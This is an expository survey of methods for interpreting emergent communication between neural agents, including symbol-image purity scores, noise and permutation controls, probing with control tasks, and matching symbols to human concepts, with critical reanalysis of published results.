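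Andreas and Klein also tried to build new phrases by finding a single matrix that would turn the vector for any description into the vector for its negation, for example from "green" to "not green". They fitted the matrix to known pairs by least squares, then applied it to new messages. The decoder's decisions agreed with the negated description for 97 percent of objects, and across all scenes for 45 percent of messages. Similar matrices for combining two messages gave 92 and 19 percent for "or", and 90 and 37 percent for "and". With operations like these, a translator could express a message as "not" plus a known phrase. However, the tests used only messages that had an exact equivalent among the human formulas, so they give no evidence about the structure of other messages. Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several operations are applied in sequence.

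Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, also focused on the listener's beliefs but showed them as pictures. Their listener moves around a grid and uses each message to predict what it will observe later, including things outside its view. A generative model makes these predictions, so researchers can display them as images. This avoids having to match every belief to a phrase from a list, but people have to work out what the images have in common.

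Other researchers have trained translators without comparing beliefs. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) trained an agent to replace a member of an existing team without practicing with that team. The agent first develops its own protocol in self-play, then learns to translate between its protocol and the team's from recordings of the team. This worked significantly better than imitating the team when recordings were scarce, and the agent also learned to cooperate with a human from manually collected data. Because the translations are meant for cooperation, people don't need to be able to read them.

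Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, say the 2017 method depends on parallel data, although Andreas and colleagues say they had none. Both descriptions have some basis, because nobody paired the agent's messages with human phrases, but the method needs phrases labelled with game states, and researchers can find a matching message for each phrase by running the agent in the labelled state. Levy and colleagues instead translate using unpaired collections of agent messages and English captions.

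In 2017, Andreas and colleagues suggested that their analysis could apply to any network that encodes an input and then decodes it. Natural language autoencoders, a recent technique for reading the internal vectors of language models, have a similar structure but test descriptions by reconstruction instead of belief matching. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that one network describes a vector in English and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can identify a vector even though nothing checks the explanation it gives. Belief matching has the same weakness. If every magenta square in the sample is also brighter than its distractor, "magenta" will score well as a translation of a message that only means "the brighter one".

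## Reading symbols from the images that trigger them

Belief matching can only return phrases that are already on a list. With a discrete protocol, a simpler first step is to look at the images that trigger each symbol. If a sender produces symbol 7 for forty photographs and nearly all of them show cars, "car" is a sensible first guess at the symbol's meaning, even if no one had listed it beforehand.

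To do this systematically, a researcher freezes the trained sender so that it stops learning, runs it on several thousand new images, and sorts the images into one pile for each symbol they trigger. The researcher then looks through a random sample from each pile and tries to name what the images share. Random sampling matters because it is easy to pick a dozen photographs that make any symbol look consistent. People also see themes in almost any collection of pictures, so the researcher next scores the piles against labels that people gave the same images for some other purpose. Finally, the researcher runs controls to find out how the agents would score if their symbols were unrelated to the objects in the pictures.

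### Purity, mutual information and WordNet similarity

Purity is the share of images that carry the most common label among the images given the same symbol. Suppose a sender with two symbols sees 50 cats and 50 dogs. It uses symbol 1 for 40 cats and 10 dogs, and symbol 2 for 10 cats and 40 dogs. For each symbol, 40 of the 50 images carry the most common label, so purity is 0.8.

Normalized mutual information measures how much the symbol reduces uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Before the symbol arrives, cat and dog are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits, so the symbol has removed 0.28 bits. Dividing this by the average of the label's entropy and the symbol's entropy (both 1 bit here) gives a score between 0 and 1. Here the score is 0.28,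 much lower than the purity of 0.8.

*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) also uses a score that gives partial credit when labels are different but related. The score is based on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, where a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on. Two labels d steps apart in the tree have a similarity of 1/(1 + d). "Dog" and "cat" are four steps apart, so they score 0.2, and two images with the same label score 1. The final score is the average over all pairs of images that share a symbol. Each pile in the example contains 825 pairs with matching labels and 400 mixed pairs, so its score is (825 + 400 × 0.2) / 1,225, or about 0.74.

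The three scores can disagree badly about the same code:

| Code for 50 cats and 50 dogs | Purity | Normalized mutual information | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, split 40 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| A separate symbol for every image | 1.00 | 0.26 | no pairs to compare |
| One symbol for all images | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

A sender that gives every photograph its own symbol gets perfect purity, while one that always produces the same symbol still gets 0.50 for purity and 0.60 for WordNet similarity, although its messages carry no information. These scores mean little unless they are compared with the scores expected by chance for the same number of symbols and the same labels.

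### Photographs of the same dog, and of different dogs

Lazaridou and colleagues used purity to compare their agents' symbols with human categories. They tested two kinds of sender. The "informed" sender compares the two photographs number by number, while the "agnostic" sender is a plain network that has to learn to compare them. Given 100 symbols, the informed sender used up to 58 and the agnostic sender only two. Summarising how the informed sender used its 58 symbols took about 50 independent dimensions, so they were not just synonyms.

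In this first game, both agents saw the same two photographs, so they could have relied on any accidental detail, such as a bright corner. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore designed a second game in which the agents see different photographs of the same kinds of object. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so a bright corner in the sender's photograph would not help the receiver.

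The table gives purity in percent for both games, with the purity expected from shuffled symbols in brackets.

| Sender and vocabulary | Same photographs | Different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 symbols | 41 (23) | 45 (24) |
| Informed, 10 symbols | 32 (17) | 37 (18) |
| Agnostic, 100 symbols | 19 (15) | 23 (16) |
| Agnostic, 10 symbols | 21 (15) | 28 (16) |

The published paper mislabels the bracketed figures for the first game as the difference between observed and chance purity. With two symbols, purity can't exceed the combined share of the two largest categories, and chance purity can't fall below the share of the largest. A two-symbol code with 21 percent purity can therefore exceed chance by at most 10.5 points, but the paper lists 15. If the figures are read as chance levels, they fit those for the second game.

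On this reading, the different photographs raised the margin over chance by 3 to 6 points in every row. In the first game, the two-symbol codes that looked like "living" and "non-living" beat chance by only 4 to 6 points, which is statistically significant but very little to base a translation on.

Lazaridou and colleagues then tried to make the symbols match English words. The sender spent half its training on the game and half on learning the names of 100 kinds of object, using some of the same network layers for both. It now used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70 percent (chance would be 33 percent). The target belonged to one of the named kinds in 632 test pairs, and the sender produced the symbol for the right name in 47 percent of these (chance would be 1 percent).

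The human guessing test, in which the sender's word for a stretch of sea was "dolphin", used a second set of photographs. The sender's word appeared among people's descriptions of the same pictures in only 8 percent of those pairs. Most of the correct guesses must therefore have depended on association. For instance, eight of ten participants matched "fence" to a patch of land.

### Noise in place of photographs

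Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games with the informed sender and trained 100 pairs of agents on each. They wanted to know what the agents' networks did with the pictures before choosing a symbol. The method they used, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience and compares two sets of vectors for the same images:

1. Take every possible pair of images and compute how similar their vectors are in the first set. With 4,610 test images there are about 10.6 million pairs.
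2. Do the same in the second set.
3. Rank the pairs by similarity in each set and correlate the two rankings.

A score of 1 means that both networks rank all the pairs in the same order of similarity. The vectors can have different lengths because the method only compares similarities within each set.

In the game with identical photographs, 96 of the 100 pairs learned to communicate. The senders and receivers in these pairs ended with a score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the image vectors they had started from. In the four pairs that failed, the agents scored only 0.39 with each other, while the sender stayed closer to its input, at 0.58. Learning to communicate apparently moved both agents away from the vision network's image vectors.

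Bouchacourt and Baroni's results contradict one innocent explanation for this, that agents that never have to tell one dog from another could lose the differences between dogs and keep only the category. If that were happening, photographs of the same kind of object would be more similar in the sender's representations than in the input. Instead, their similarity fell from 1.94 standard deviations above average in the input to 0.57 in the sender. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

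They then replaced the image vectors with vectors of random numbers. Agents trained on identical photographs picked the right noise vector 95 percent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents trained on identical photographs scored only 72 percent when sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same objects. If their symbols named objects, they should have done much better on this test than on noise.

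The agents could succeed on noise even if their symbols stand for a distinction that people make in photographs. Suppose that one direction in the space of image vectors separates living things from artefacts, and that the sender's symbol depends on which of the two vectors lies further along it. Two random vectors also lie at different points along that direction, so the same rule would tell them apart. The avocados and the telephone count against this explanation, as does the general loss of similarity within categories.

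In another test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, switching which vector was the target. The most probable symbol changed for more than 99 percent of pairs, which they take as a sign that the sender compares its two inputs instead of naming the target. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a sender that ignored the distractor and named the target would also change its symbol whenever the two vectors had different names. With 100 equally common names, that would happen 99 percent of the time. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be more informative, since only a sender that compares its inputs should then change its symbol.

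The game with different photographs did slightly better on these measures. Similarity within a kind of object fell less, to 1.07, and similarity within broad classes such as mammals and furniture rose a little. But the game was hard to learn, and only 19 of the 100 pairs succeeded. It also needs someone to sort the photographs by category in advance, so its design builds in human categories.

### Why random piles can win

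A proof in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) makes Bouchacourt and Baroni's result look less surprising. If the sender sees only the target and the receiver has learned exactly which images trigger each message, a receiver facing one distractor has to guess only when that distractor would have triggered the same message. This happens in a fraction Σ P(m)² of rounds, where P(m) is the share of images that trigger message m. With ten equally common messages, the fraction is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the receiver guesses in a tenth of rounds and is right 95 percent of the time overall.

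The formula does not depend on which images share a message. Dividing the photographs at random into ten equal groups would score at least as high as any sensible way of sorting them into ten groups.

The result changes if the receiver has to produce the target itself and loses points for the squared distance between its output and the original. Its best output is then the average of the images in the pile, and the expected loss is the variance within piles. The agents can reduce this loss only by putting similar images together. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal protocol for this reconstruction game groups images that are closer to each other than average, if the agents can represent at least one optimal protocol and the receiver has no limits on what it can learn.

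Real networks have limits, and these seem to help. On handwritten digits, agents trained to pick out a target produced piles with 31 percent less variance than shuffled piles of the same sizes, although the proof does not require any reduction. Agents trained to reconstruct the digits achieved a 64 percent reduction. But reconstruction agents were worse at identifying targets. On pictures of coloured shapes, they picked the target from 41 candidates only 32 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for agents trained to do that. "Closer" here means closer in Euclidean distance, and Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that for raw pixels this may be a poor guide to what people find similar.

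### Giving the agents different views

To get readable symbols, researchers therefore have to change the game so that unreadable ones stop working. Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, compare the unreadable codes to hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. A hash identifies a picture without describing it. They used Havrylov and Titov's game with 127 distractors, on small photographs from ten classes such as cars and birds.

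The receiver ranked all 128 candidates by how well they fitted the message, to measure how much of the message concerned the class. On average, 13.7 of the candidates belong to the target's class. If the message described the class perfectly, these would fill the top places, with an average rank of 7.35. If it were a pure hash, they would be scattered through the ranking and their average rank would be about 60.

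Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, report an average rank of 57.1 for agents that learned to see by playing the game, so their messages were nearly pure hashes. The agents found the target 94 percent of the time. Adding noise to the sender's picture made no difference, and rotating it lowered the rank only to 55.8. But when the program cropped and recoloured the picture independently for each agent, the rank fell to 42.4 and the success rate fell to 72 percent.

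A different remedy, used in the 2019 experiments, was to have one agent also predict how far the sender's picture had been rotated. The idea is that an agent needs to recognise a horse to know which way up it goes. This brought the rank to about 43 when the sender made the prediction. Combining the two remedies in 2021 gave a success rate of 53 percent and a rank of 37.2, which is a little over two-fifths of the way from a pure hash to a pure description of the class.

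A message that conveyed only the class would let the receiver find the target about 7 percent of the time, so even these messages contain a lot of other information. That information might describe colour or pose, or be a hash that survives cropping. Mihai and Hare say they have no easy way to find out which.

Dessì and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale. They trained two neural network agents from scratch on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection, without showing them the labels. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 images, so chance accuracy was 0.8 percent. In some runs both agents saw the same image, and in others each saw a separately cropped, recoloured and blurred version. The agents either shared one vision network or had one each.

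For comparison, Dessì and colleagues grouped images without any communication between agents. They took the image vectors from SimCLR, a method that trains a vision network without labels by making altered views of the same image produce similar vectors. They then sorted these vectors into 2,048 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres.

| | Target found | Target found in noise | Normalized mutual information | WordNet similarity |
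|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same view, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Same view, shared vision network | 92.8% | 84.7% | not above chance | not above chance |
| Altered views, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Altered views, shared vision network | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| k-means on SimCLR vectors | – | – | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The altered views reduced performance on noise to chance and performance on photographs by about 10 points. The most successful agents used symbols with no detectable relation to what the photographs showed.

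Most of the 0.58 score for agreement with ImageNet's labels is an artefact of having so many symbols. With 50,000 test images and about 2,000 symbols, each symbol covers roughly 24 images. Even if images were assigned to symbols at random, knowing the symbol would narrow the label from 1,000 possibilities (10 bits) to about 24 (4.6 bits). That removes 5.4 bits, and dividing by an average entropy of about 10.5 bits gives a score of roughly 0.5. The agents' gain over chance is therefore somewhat less than 0.1. The WordNet score is also low. Two images with the same label score 1, so an average of 0.18 means that fewer than 18 percent of image pairs with the same symbol show the same class.

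The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the piles, because it shows that clustering without any communication matched the ImageNet labels as well as the agents' symbols did. The altered views probably produced the sensible groups in both cases, with the need to communicate adding little. The alterations also reflect the researcher's decisions about what should count. A researcher who recolours every picture, for example, has decided that exact colour should not, so a protocol that describes colours precisely could not develop.

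### Symbols that need a phrase

Dessì and colleagues published random samples of the images that triggered their agents' nine most frequent symbols. One sample showed birds on branches, another showed dogs indoors, and a third showed objects that glow in the dark. These groups are easy to understand, but English has no single word for any of them.

Such symbols get low scores on measures based on labels. ImageNet sorts birds by species, so a symbol that covered birds on branches from 50 species equally would have a purity of 2 percent. Its WordNet similarity would be somewhat higher because of the birds, but would not reflect the branches. A perfectly readable symbol can therefore score poorly, so the random samples are worth looking at even when the scores are low. Agents can also group images in ways that people understand immediately but have never needed a word for. Such symbols can be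 useful to the agents, which found the target 72 percent of the time among photographs from 80 new categories, many of which still showed birds in trees and things that glow.

A phrase describing a pile of images needs more testing than a single word does, because there are so many phrases to choose from. Every image in a pile may show a bird on a branch, but the sender may still use a different symbol for other birds on branches. Two of the nine symbols seemed to overlap in this way, one covering living things in grass and the other mammals in grass. A reader who knew only the phrases could not tell which symbol the sender would use for a cow in a meadow.

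The phrase can also be too narrow. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) had agents send vectors of 64 numbers. The researchers then broke these vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. The images closest to one feature showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including one drawing. In photographs of places, the same feature picked out killer whales and people in black clothes, often against snow or a tablecloth. In portraits of celebrities, it picked out mostly dark backgrounds or dark skin. "Black dog" therefore describes the first set of images well but is a bad translation of the feature. The researchers suggest that the feature may combine simpler properties, such as the colours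 of the foreground and background, which happened to occur together in the original images.

### Image games in 2026

The best recent evidence for recognisable categories comes from agents that share neither a vision network nor a reward. In Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi's *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), one agent proposes a five-token caption for a photograph from a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The listener makes its own caption for the same photograph and checks how well each caption predicts the output of the listener's own vision network. It always accepts the proposal if it fits better, and accepts it half the time if it fits only half as well. The listener then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles. The vision networks had learned without human labels, and the captions started out as random tokens.

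The captions that both agents came to share corresponded to recognisable visual categories. The number of shared captions depended on how similar the agents' vision networks were. With identical networks, an agent could use the other's caption to pick the right image out of ten 76 percent of the time. With a large and a small version of the same network, accuracy was 62 percent, and the agents shared 39 percent fewer captions. With two quite different networks, accuracy was 36 percent, and the few shared captions covered large, mixed groups of objects. These figures are averages over only three training runs for each pairing.

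Ochiai and colleagues also ran a version in which the listener accepted every proposal. The agents agreed strongly on which images deserved similar captions but used an average of only 3.5 different captions, compared with about 91 in the normal game. Like the score of 0.98 in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment, this result shows that two agents can agree almost completely while communicating little about the pictures.

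Other recent results are less encouraging for matching each part of a message to a word. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automated the inspection and reversed its direction. The program starts from an attribute described in human terms, collects the messages for all images that have it, and looks for positions that never change across those messages. On drawings of two shapes, it found that one sender's messages marked whether both shapes were filled in, but contained nothing about where one shape lay relative to the other.

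The agents found the target about 95 percent of the time on photographs of people, animals and round objects, but the similarity between images' attributes had almost no correlation with the similarity between their messages. Vanderplaetse and colleagues did find some rules, which tied a whole pattern of symbols to one value of one attribute, such as skateboarding. A dictionary for this protocol would have to list whole messages, because individual symbols don't seem to mean anything by themselves.

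In other systems, smaller units can have meanings. In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026), a vision network learned to describe images as a string of bits, and individual bits responded to visual attributes shared across ImageNet classes. The paper's example images for one bit came from the classes warplane, black stork and kite.

*EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) trains an image generator on pairs of messages and pictures, without labels, then compares the pictures it generates from messages with the originals. A message about a category that nobody has labeled can still score well, but a person has to look at the generated pictures and describe what they have in common. For long messages, researchers also train classifiers to detect particular concepts, or translate the whole message into a sentence.

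Image games can now produce groups that people recognise, without human labels at any stage of training. It is still unclear how closely those groups match the categories people use, partly because few studies run the same controls.

### The controls an inspection needs

Noise input is the easiest control to run. It is more informative when agents succeed on noise, which shows that their code works without objects, than when they fail, which may only mean that their code is poor. When Dessì and colleagues retrained the old informed sender with 127 distractors, it scored 0.8 percent on noise, exactly at chance, but it found the right photograph only 31 percent of the time.

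Where the noise enters also matters. Bouchacourt and Baroni gave random vectors directly to the agents, while Dessì and colleagues made images out of random pixels and passed them through the vision networks. If a vision network turns all such images into nearly the same vector, the agents will fail regardless of what their symbols mean. This could explain why all of Mahaut and colleagues' agents, which relied on frozen vision networks, performed at chance on noise. Measuring how much the networks' outputs vary across noise images would show whether it does.

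A permutation test estimates the score that chance alone would produce. The researcher shuffles the symbols among the images, keeping the number of images per symbol the same, and recalculates the score many times. The published score should appear next to the average score for shuffled symbols, because with 50,000 images even a tiny difference between the two can be statistically significant. Automatic rule-finding needs the same test, because when an attribute occurs in only a few images, their messages can have the same symbol in the same position by chance.

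The clustering baseline tests whether communication contributed anything. It should use the vectors the agents received, where these exist, and as many clusters as the agents used symbols. If k-means groups the same images of birds on branches, the category was already present in the vision network, and the agents only assigned a symbol to it.

That makes it important to know how the vision network was trained. The highest purity in Lazaridou and colleagues' original games, 46 percent, came from agents whose input for each photograph was a list of 1,000 scores, one for each of ImageNet's human labels. In Mihai and Hare's unaltered game, a vision network trained on labelled photographs improved the average rank from 57.1 to 46.3. Six of the seven networks in Mahaut and colleagues' main experiments were also trained on labels. When agents like these sort animals from vehicles, they may only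 be reproducing categories from the human labels. To reveal the agents' own categories, an inspection has to start from vision networks trained without human labels, as in the experiments of Dessì and colleagues and of Ochiai and colleagues.

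## Probing messages for human concepts

Sorting images by the symbol they trigger works best when each message is a single symbol. It is little help with a vector of 64 numbers, or with ten-symbol messages that hardly ever repeat. For these, researchers usually start with a human concept, such as "red", and train a small model, called a probe, to predict it from the message.

### Training and judging a probe

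The researcher freezes the trained agents, runs the sender on several thousand scenes and saves each message with a label for its scene, such as "red" or "not red". The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. Many probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the message by a weight, add up the results and predict "red" if the total is high enough.

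A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another is the accuracy of the same probe trained on the output of a network with random weights. That output often retains a surprising amount of information about the network's input. For an upper limit, the researcher can train a model to predict the concept from the original scene.

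An upper limit would have helped in Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid had to stand on a treasure at the same time, and each sent one of four symbols at every step. A probe used the symbol to predict the direction of the treasure from the sender, as one of four quadrants. It was right 58 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, and Zhang calls the protocol relevant to the task but opaque. However, two of the symbols made up 77 percent of all use. If those shares still held during the test and the quadrants were equally common, no probe could have scored above 25 + 25 + 23 = 73 percent, however neatly the symbols matched the quadrants. (Zhang also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for this code, although four symbols allow at most 2, so the figures need some caution.)

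### Concepts that the receiver ignores

Zhang's probe doesn't show whether the agents used each other's symbols. They may not have needed to, since each agent could see its own position and the treasure. Both could have walked to the treasure and waited there without reading any messages.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a clear case of messages that carried information the receiver didn't use. Two agents exchanged messages, then each chose an action and received a reward set by a payoff table that changed every round. The messages came to predict the sender's own next action. When Lowe and colleagues repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the mutual information between a sender's original message and its action fell only from 0.202 to 0.198 in the smallest games.

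This happened because one hidden layer fed both the action and the message, and that layer learned to separate situations by the action they called for. Any output computed from that layer therefore reflected the action, even an untrained message output (0.171). When the agents used separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for a link between messages and what the sender sees or does, and "positive listening" for a message's effect on the receiver. A probe measures only signalling. To measure listening, they gave the receiver every possible message in the same situation and recorded how its action probabilities changed. In games with four actions, the message made almost no difference 98 percent of the time. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts this measure to vectors that language models send each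 other.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that language models' choices in simple games depended on features of the number sequences they received from each other, but stresses that this does not amount to a protocol anyone could decode.

Another way to test whether an agent uses a concept is to erase the concept and see whether performance suffers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with the internal vectors of language models and found that a high probe score did not mean the model relied on the information. The erasing itself can also hurt performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions from the vectors hurt performance more than removing the concept with one common method. Two methods that erase more precisely did not have this problem.

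### Control labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If the sender uses 4-4-9 for red triangles and 8-2-1 for red squares, a probe can learn that both messages go with "red", even though they share no symbols and no part of either message stands for red.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on random labels. For messages about coloured shapes, the researcher would randomly assign a label to each kind of object, perhaps A to red triangles and B to red squares, and train the same probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the random labels.

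Hewitt and Liang tried this with word vectors from ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predicted parts of speech. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 percent accurate on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the vectors encode. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

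Random labels are not a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that a probe's success on random labels is due only to the probe. This matters for emergent protocols because, if a sender uses a unique message for each kind of object, the probe can easily look up whatever labels those objects are given. Low selectivity may then result from precise messages as well as from a powerful probe.

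The control should also test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models as they reason step by step. Its probes could have done well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning, so one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. In a referential game where brightness might explain the result, the researcher could give pictures of similar brightness the same random label.

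### New combinations and edited messages

A stricter test withholds some combinations of concepts during training. The researcher trains the probe to detect "red" in messages about triangles and squares, then tests it on messages about red circles. Memorising the training messages doesn't help with the new ones, so the probe can succeed only if messages about red targets have something in common.

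Agents can handle new combinations even when their messages match human concepts poorly. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, trained agents on coloured shapes and held back a fifth of the concepts. When the target was a single object, the agents were right 98 percent of the time on the new combinations, but the match between their messages and the concepts was barely above chance, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the agents saw different sets of objects that shared a concept, accuracy on new concepts fell to 75 percent, but the match across all concepts rose to 0.66.

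The most direct check is to edit a message and predict what the receiver will do. Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, used objects with five properties, such as size and darkness. The sender conveyed an instruction, such as "the biggest" or "the lightest", in a message of two numbers. In one version with ten objects, the receiver chose correctly 64 percent of the time. The messages for each instruction formed a tight cluster, so a probe for whole instructions would have scored almost perfectly. The average of ten messages from a cluster worked as well as a real message.

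Lan and colleagues then tested whether the messages had a separate, reusable component for "most" and found no sign of one, though the ten instructions themselves could be recovered. If there were such a component, subtracting "smallest" from "biggest" and adding "lightest" should give "darkest". Messages built this way reduced the receiver's success to 8 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a small network on all but one property to combine the messages in any way that worked. Its messages for the omitted property did little better, at 14 percent.

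### A matrix that negates a message

Andreas and Klein also edit messages, here vectors of 64 numbers, using matrices for "not", "and" and "or". They then test whether the decoder selects the same objects as the matching human formula.

To fit the negation matrix N, Andreas and Klein looked for a message f that behaved exactly like a human formula, such as "green", in every scene they sampled, and a message f′ that behaved like "not green". From many such pairs they computed the N that minimizes the sum of ‖Nf − f′‖². For "and" and "or" they fitted a matrix M so that Mf + Mf′ came close to the message for the combined formula. Using the same matrix for both messages means their order makes no difference.

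The table gives the percentage agreement between the decoder's selections and the human formula. The figures in brackets are for a literal rule that selects only objects identical to one of the original targets.

| What the decoder received | Objects | Scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 92 (74) | 63 (27) | 35 (5) |
| Negated message | 97 (50) | 81 (12) | 45 (3) |
| Two messages joined by "or" | 92 (58) | 54 (9) | 19 (1) |
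| Two messages joined by "and" | 90 (81) | 56 (19) | 37 (1) |

"Objects" counts single yes-or-no decisions, so random guessing would score 50. "Scenes" counts the scenes in which the decoder and the formula agree on every object, and a scene can have 20 objects. "Full tables" counts the messages for which they agree on every object in every sampled scene. Random guessing scores 0 on both "Scenes" and "Full tables".

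The first column can make results look better than they are. The literal rule already gets 81 percent for "and", probably because "and" excludes most objects and "no" is usually the right answer, so the 90 percent there is less impressive than its closeness to negation's 97 percent suggests. Negation is the strongest result on all three measures. In a plot of the vectors, it roughly mirrors each message across a central point, so "green" and "not green" lie on opposite sides. Still, more than half of the negated messages produced at least one error.

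Andreas and Klein tested the matrices on new messages but don't report whether any of the concepts were new. This matters because a 64 × 64 matrix can map up to 64 linearly independent vectors to any targets. If the data contained only a few dozen concepts, the matrix could have mapped each one to its negation without capturing negation in general. Fitting the matrix without "green" and then testing it on "green" would show whether it generalizes to new concepts.

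### Neural Babel

*Neural Babel* (2025), a post from UniReps, a research community that compares neural networks' representations, reused this game and tried to translate the vectors directly. Each scene had five objects that varied in colour, shape and outline. One of 72 rules, such as "not red" or "triangle or thick outline", selected some of them. The speaker saw the objects and which ones were selected, then sent 12 numbers to the listener, which decided whether each object was in the selection. The listener was right 99.56 percent of the time.

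Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It initially averaged 0.908 between messages for the same rule and 0.865 between messages for different rules, because all the messages shared a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. When UniReps subtracted the average message, similarity fell to 0.246 within rules and −0.069 between them. Messages for the same rule still varied a lot, and UniReps suggests they may also carry information about the particular scene.

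A second network then learned to turn each adjusted message into a rule of up to three words. It got 38.17 percent of the rules exactly right, compared with about 1 percent for picking one of the 72 rules at random. A perfect score was impossible because the speaker was never given the rule, and different rules can select the same objects in one scene. Counting any rule that selected the right objects as correct raised the score to 43.24 percent. But this check used only the original scene, so it also accepted rules that would select different objects in other scenes. Andreas and Klein avoided this problem by testing many scenes.

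Only 61 percent of the translator's outputs were valid rules. The rest were meaningless strings of words, which can arise because the translator chose each word separately. Suppose it gives "not red" a probability of 0.4, and "red and circle" and "red or square" 0.3 each. The most likely first word is "red" (0.6), the most likely second word is also "red" (0.4), and the most likely third is a blank (0.4). The output is "red red", which is not a rule, although the translator had narrowed 72 rules to three. Scoring such outputs as wrong makes the result hard to interpret, because it treats a fault in the translator as if the message contained no concept.

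Of the valid outputs, 70.81 percent made the right selection. This probably overstates accuracy across all messages, since clearer messages are more likely to produce valid rules. A translator that chose among the 72 complete rules would always produce valid output, so its score would be easier to interpret.

The listener's 99.56 percent is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks. The listener only had to judge the five objects in the scene, so the speaker could have described the selected objects one by one, without using a general rule. UniReps did not test the messages in other scenes.

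### Matching symbols to concepts

If the protocol is discrete, a researcher can count how often each symbol occurs with each concept instead of training a probe. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) turns these counts into a dictionary by solving an assignment problem, which matches symbols to concepts one-to-one so that the total count across the matched pairs is as high as possible.

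Suppose a sender describes 100 sets of objects, each defined by one concept, and uses one symbol for each set:

| Symbol | "red" | "blue" | "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 17 |

Each symbol must get a different concept. Starting with the largest count pairs symbol 4 with "red", which leaves symbol 9 for "triangle" and symbol 7 for "blue", a total of 30 + 17 + 2 = 49. The best assignment pairs symbol 4 with "blue", symbol 7 with "red" and symbol 9 with "triangle", for a total of 24 + 20 + 17 = 61 out of 100, or a score of 0.61. For larger tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all. If a message has several symbols or its target has several concepts, the method divides by the number of symbols or the number of concepts, whichever is larger.

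The example also shows that the best assignment isn't always the best dictionary. The assignment translates symbol 4 as "blue", but the sender uses 4 more often for red. A reader who translated each symbol as its most common concept would be right 67 times out of 100, although "blue" would then have no symbol. The score measures how close the protocol is to having exactly one symbol per concept, which is a stricter condition than being readable.

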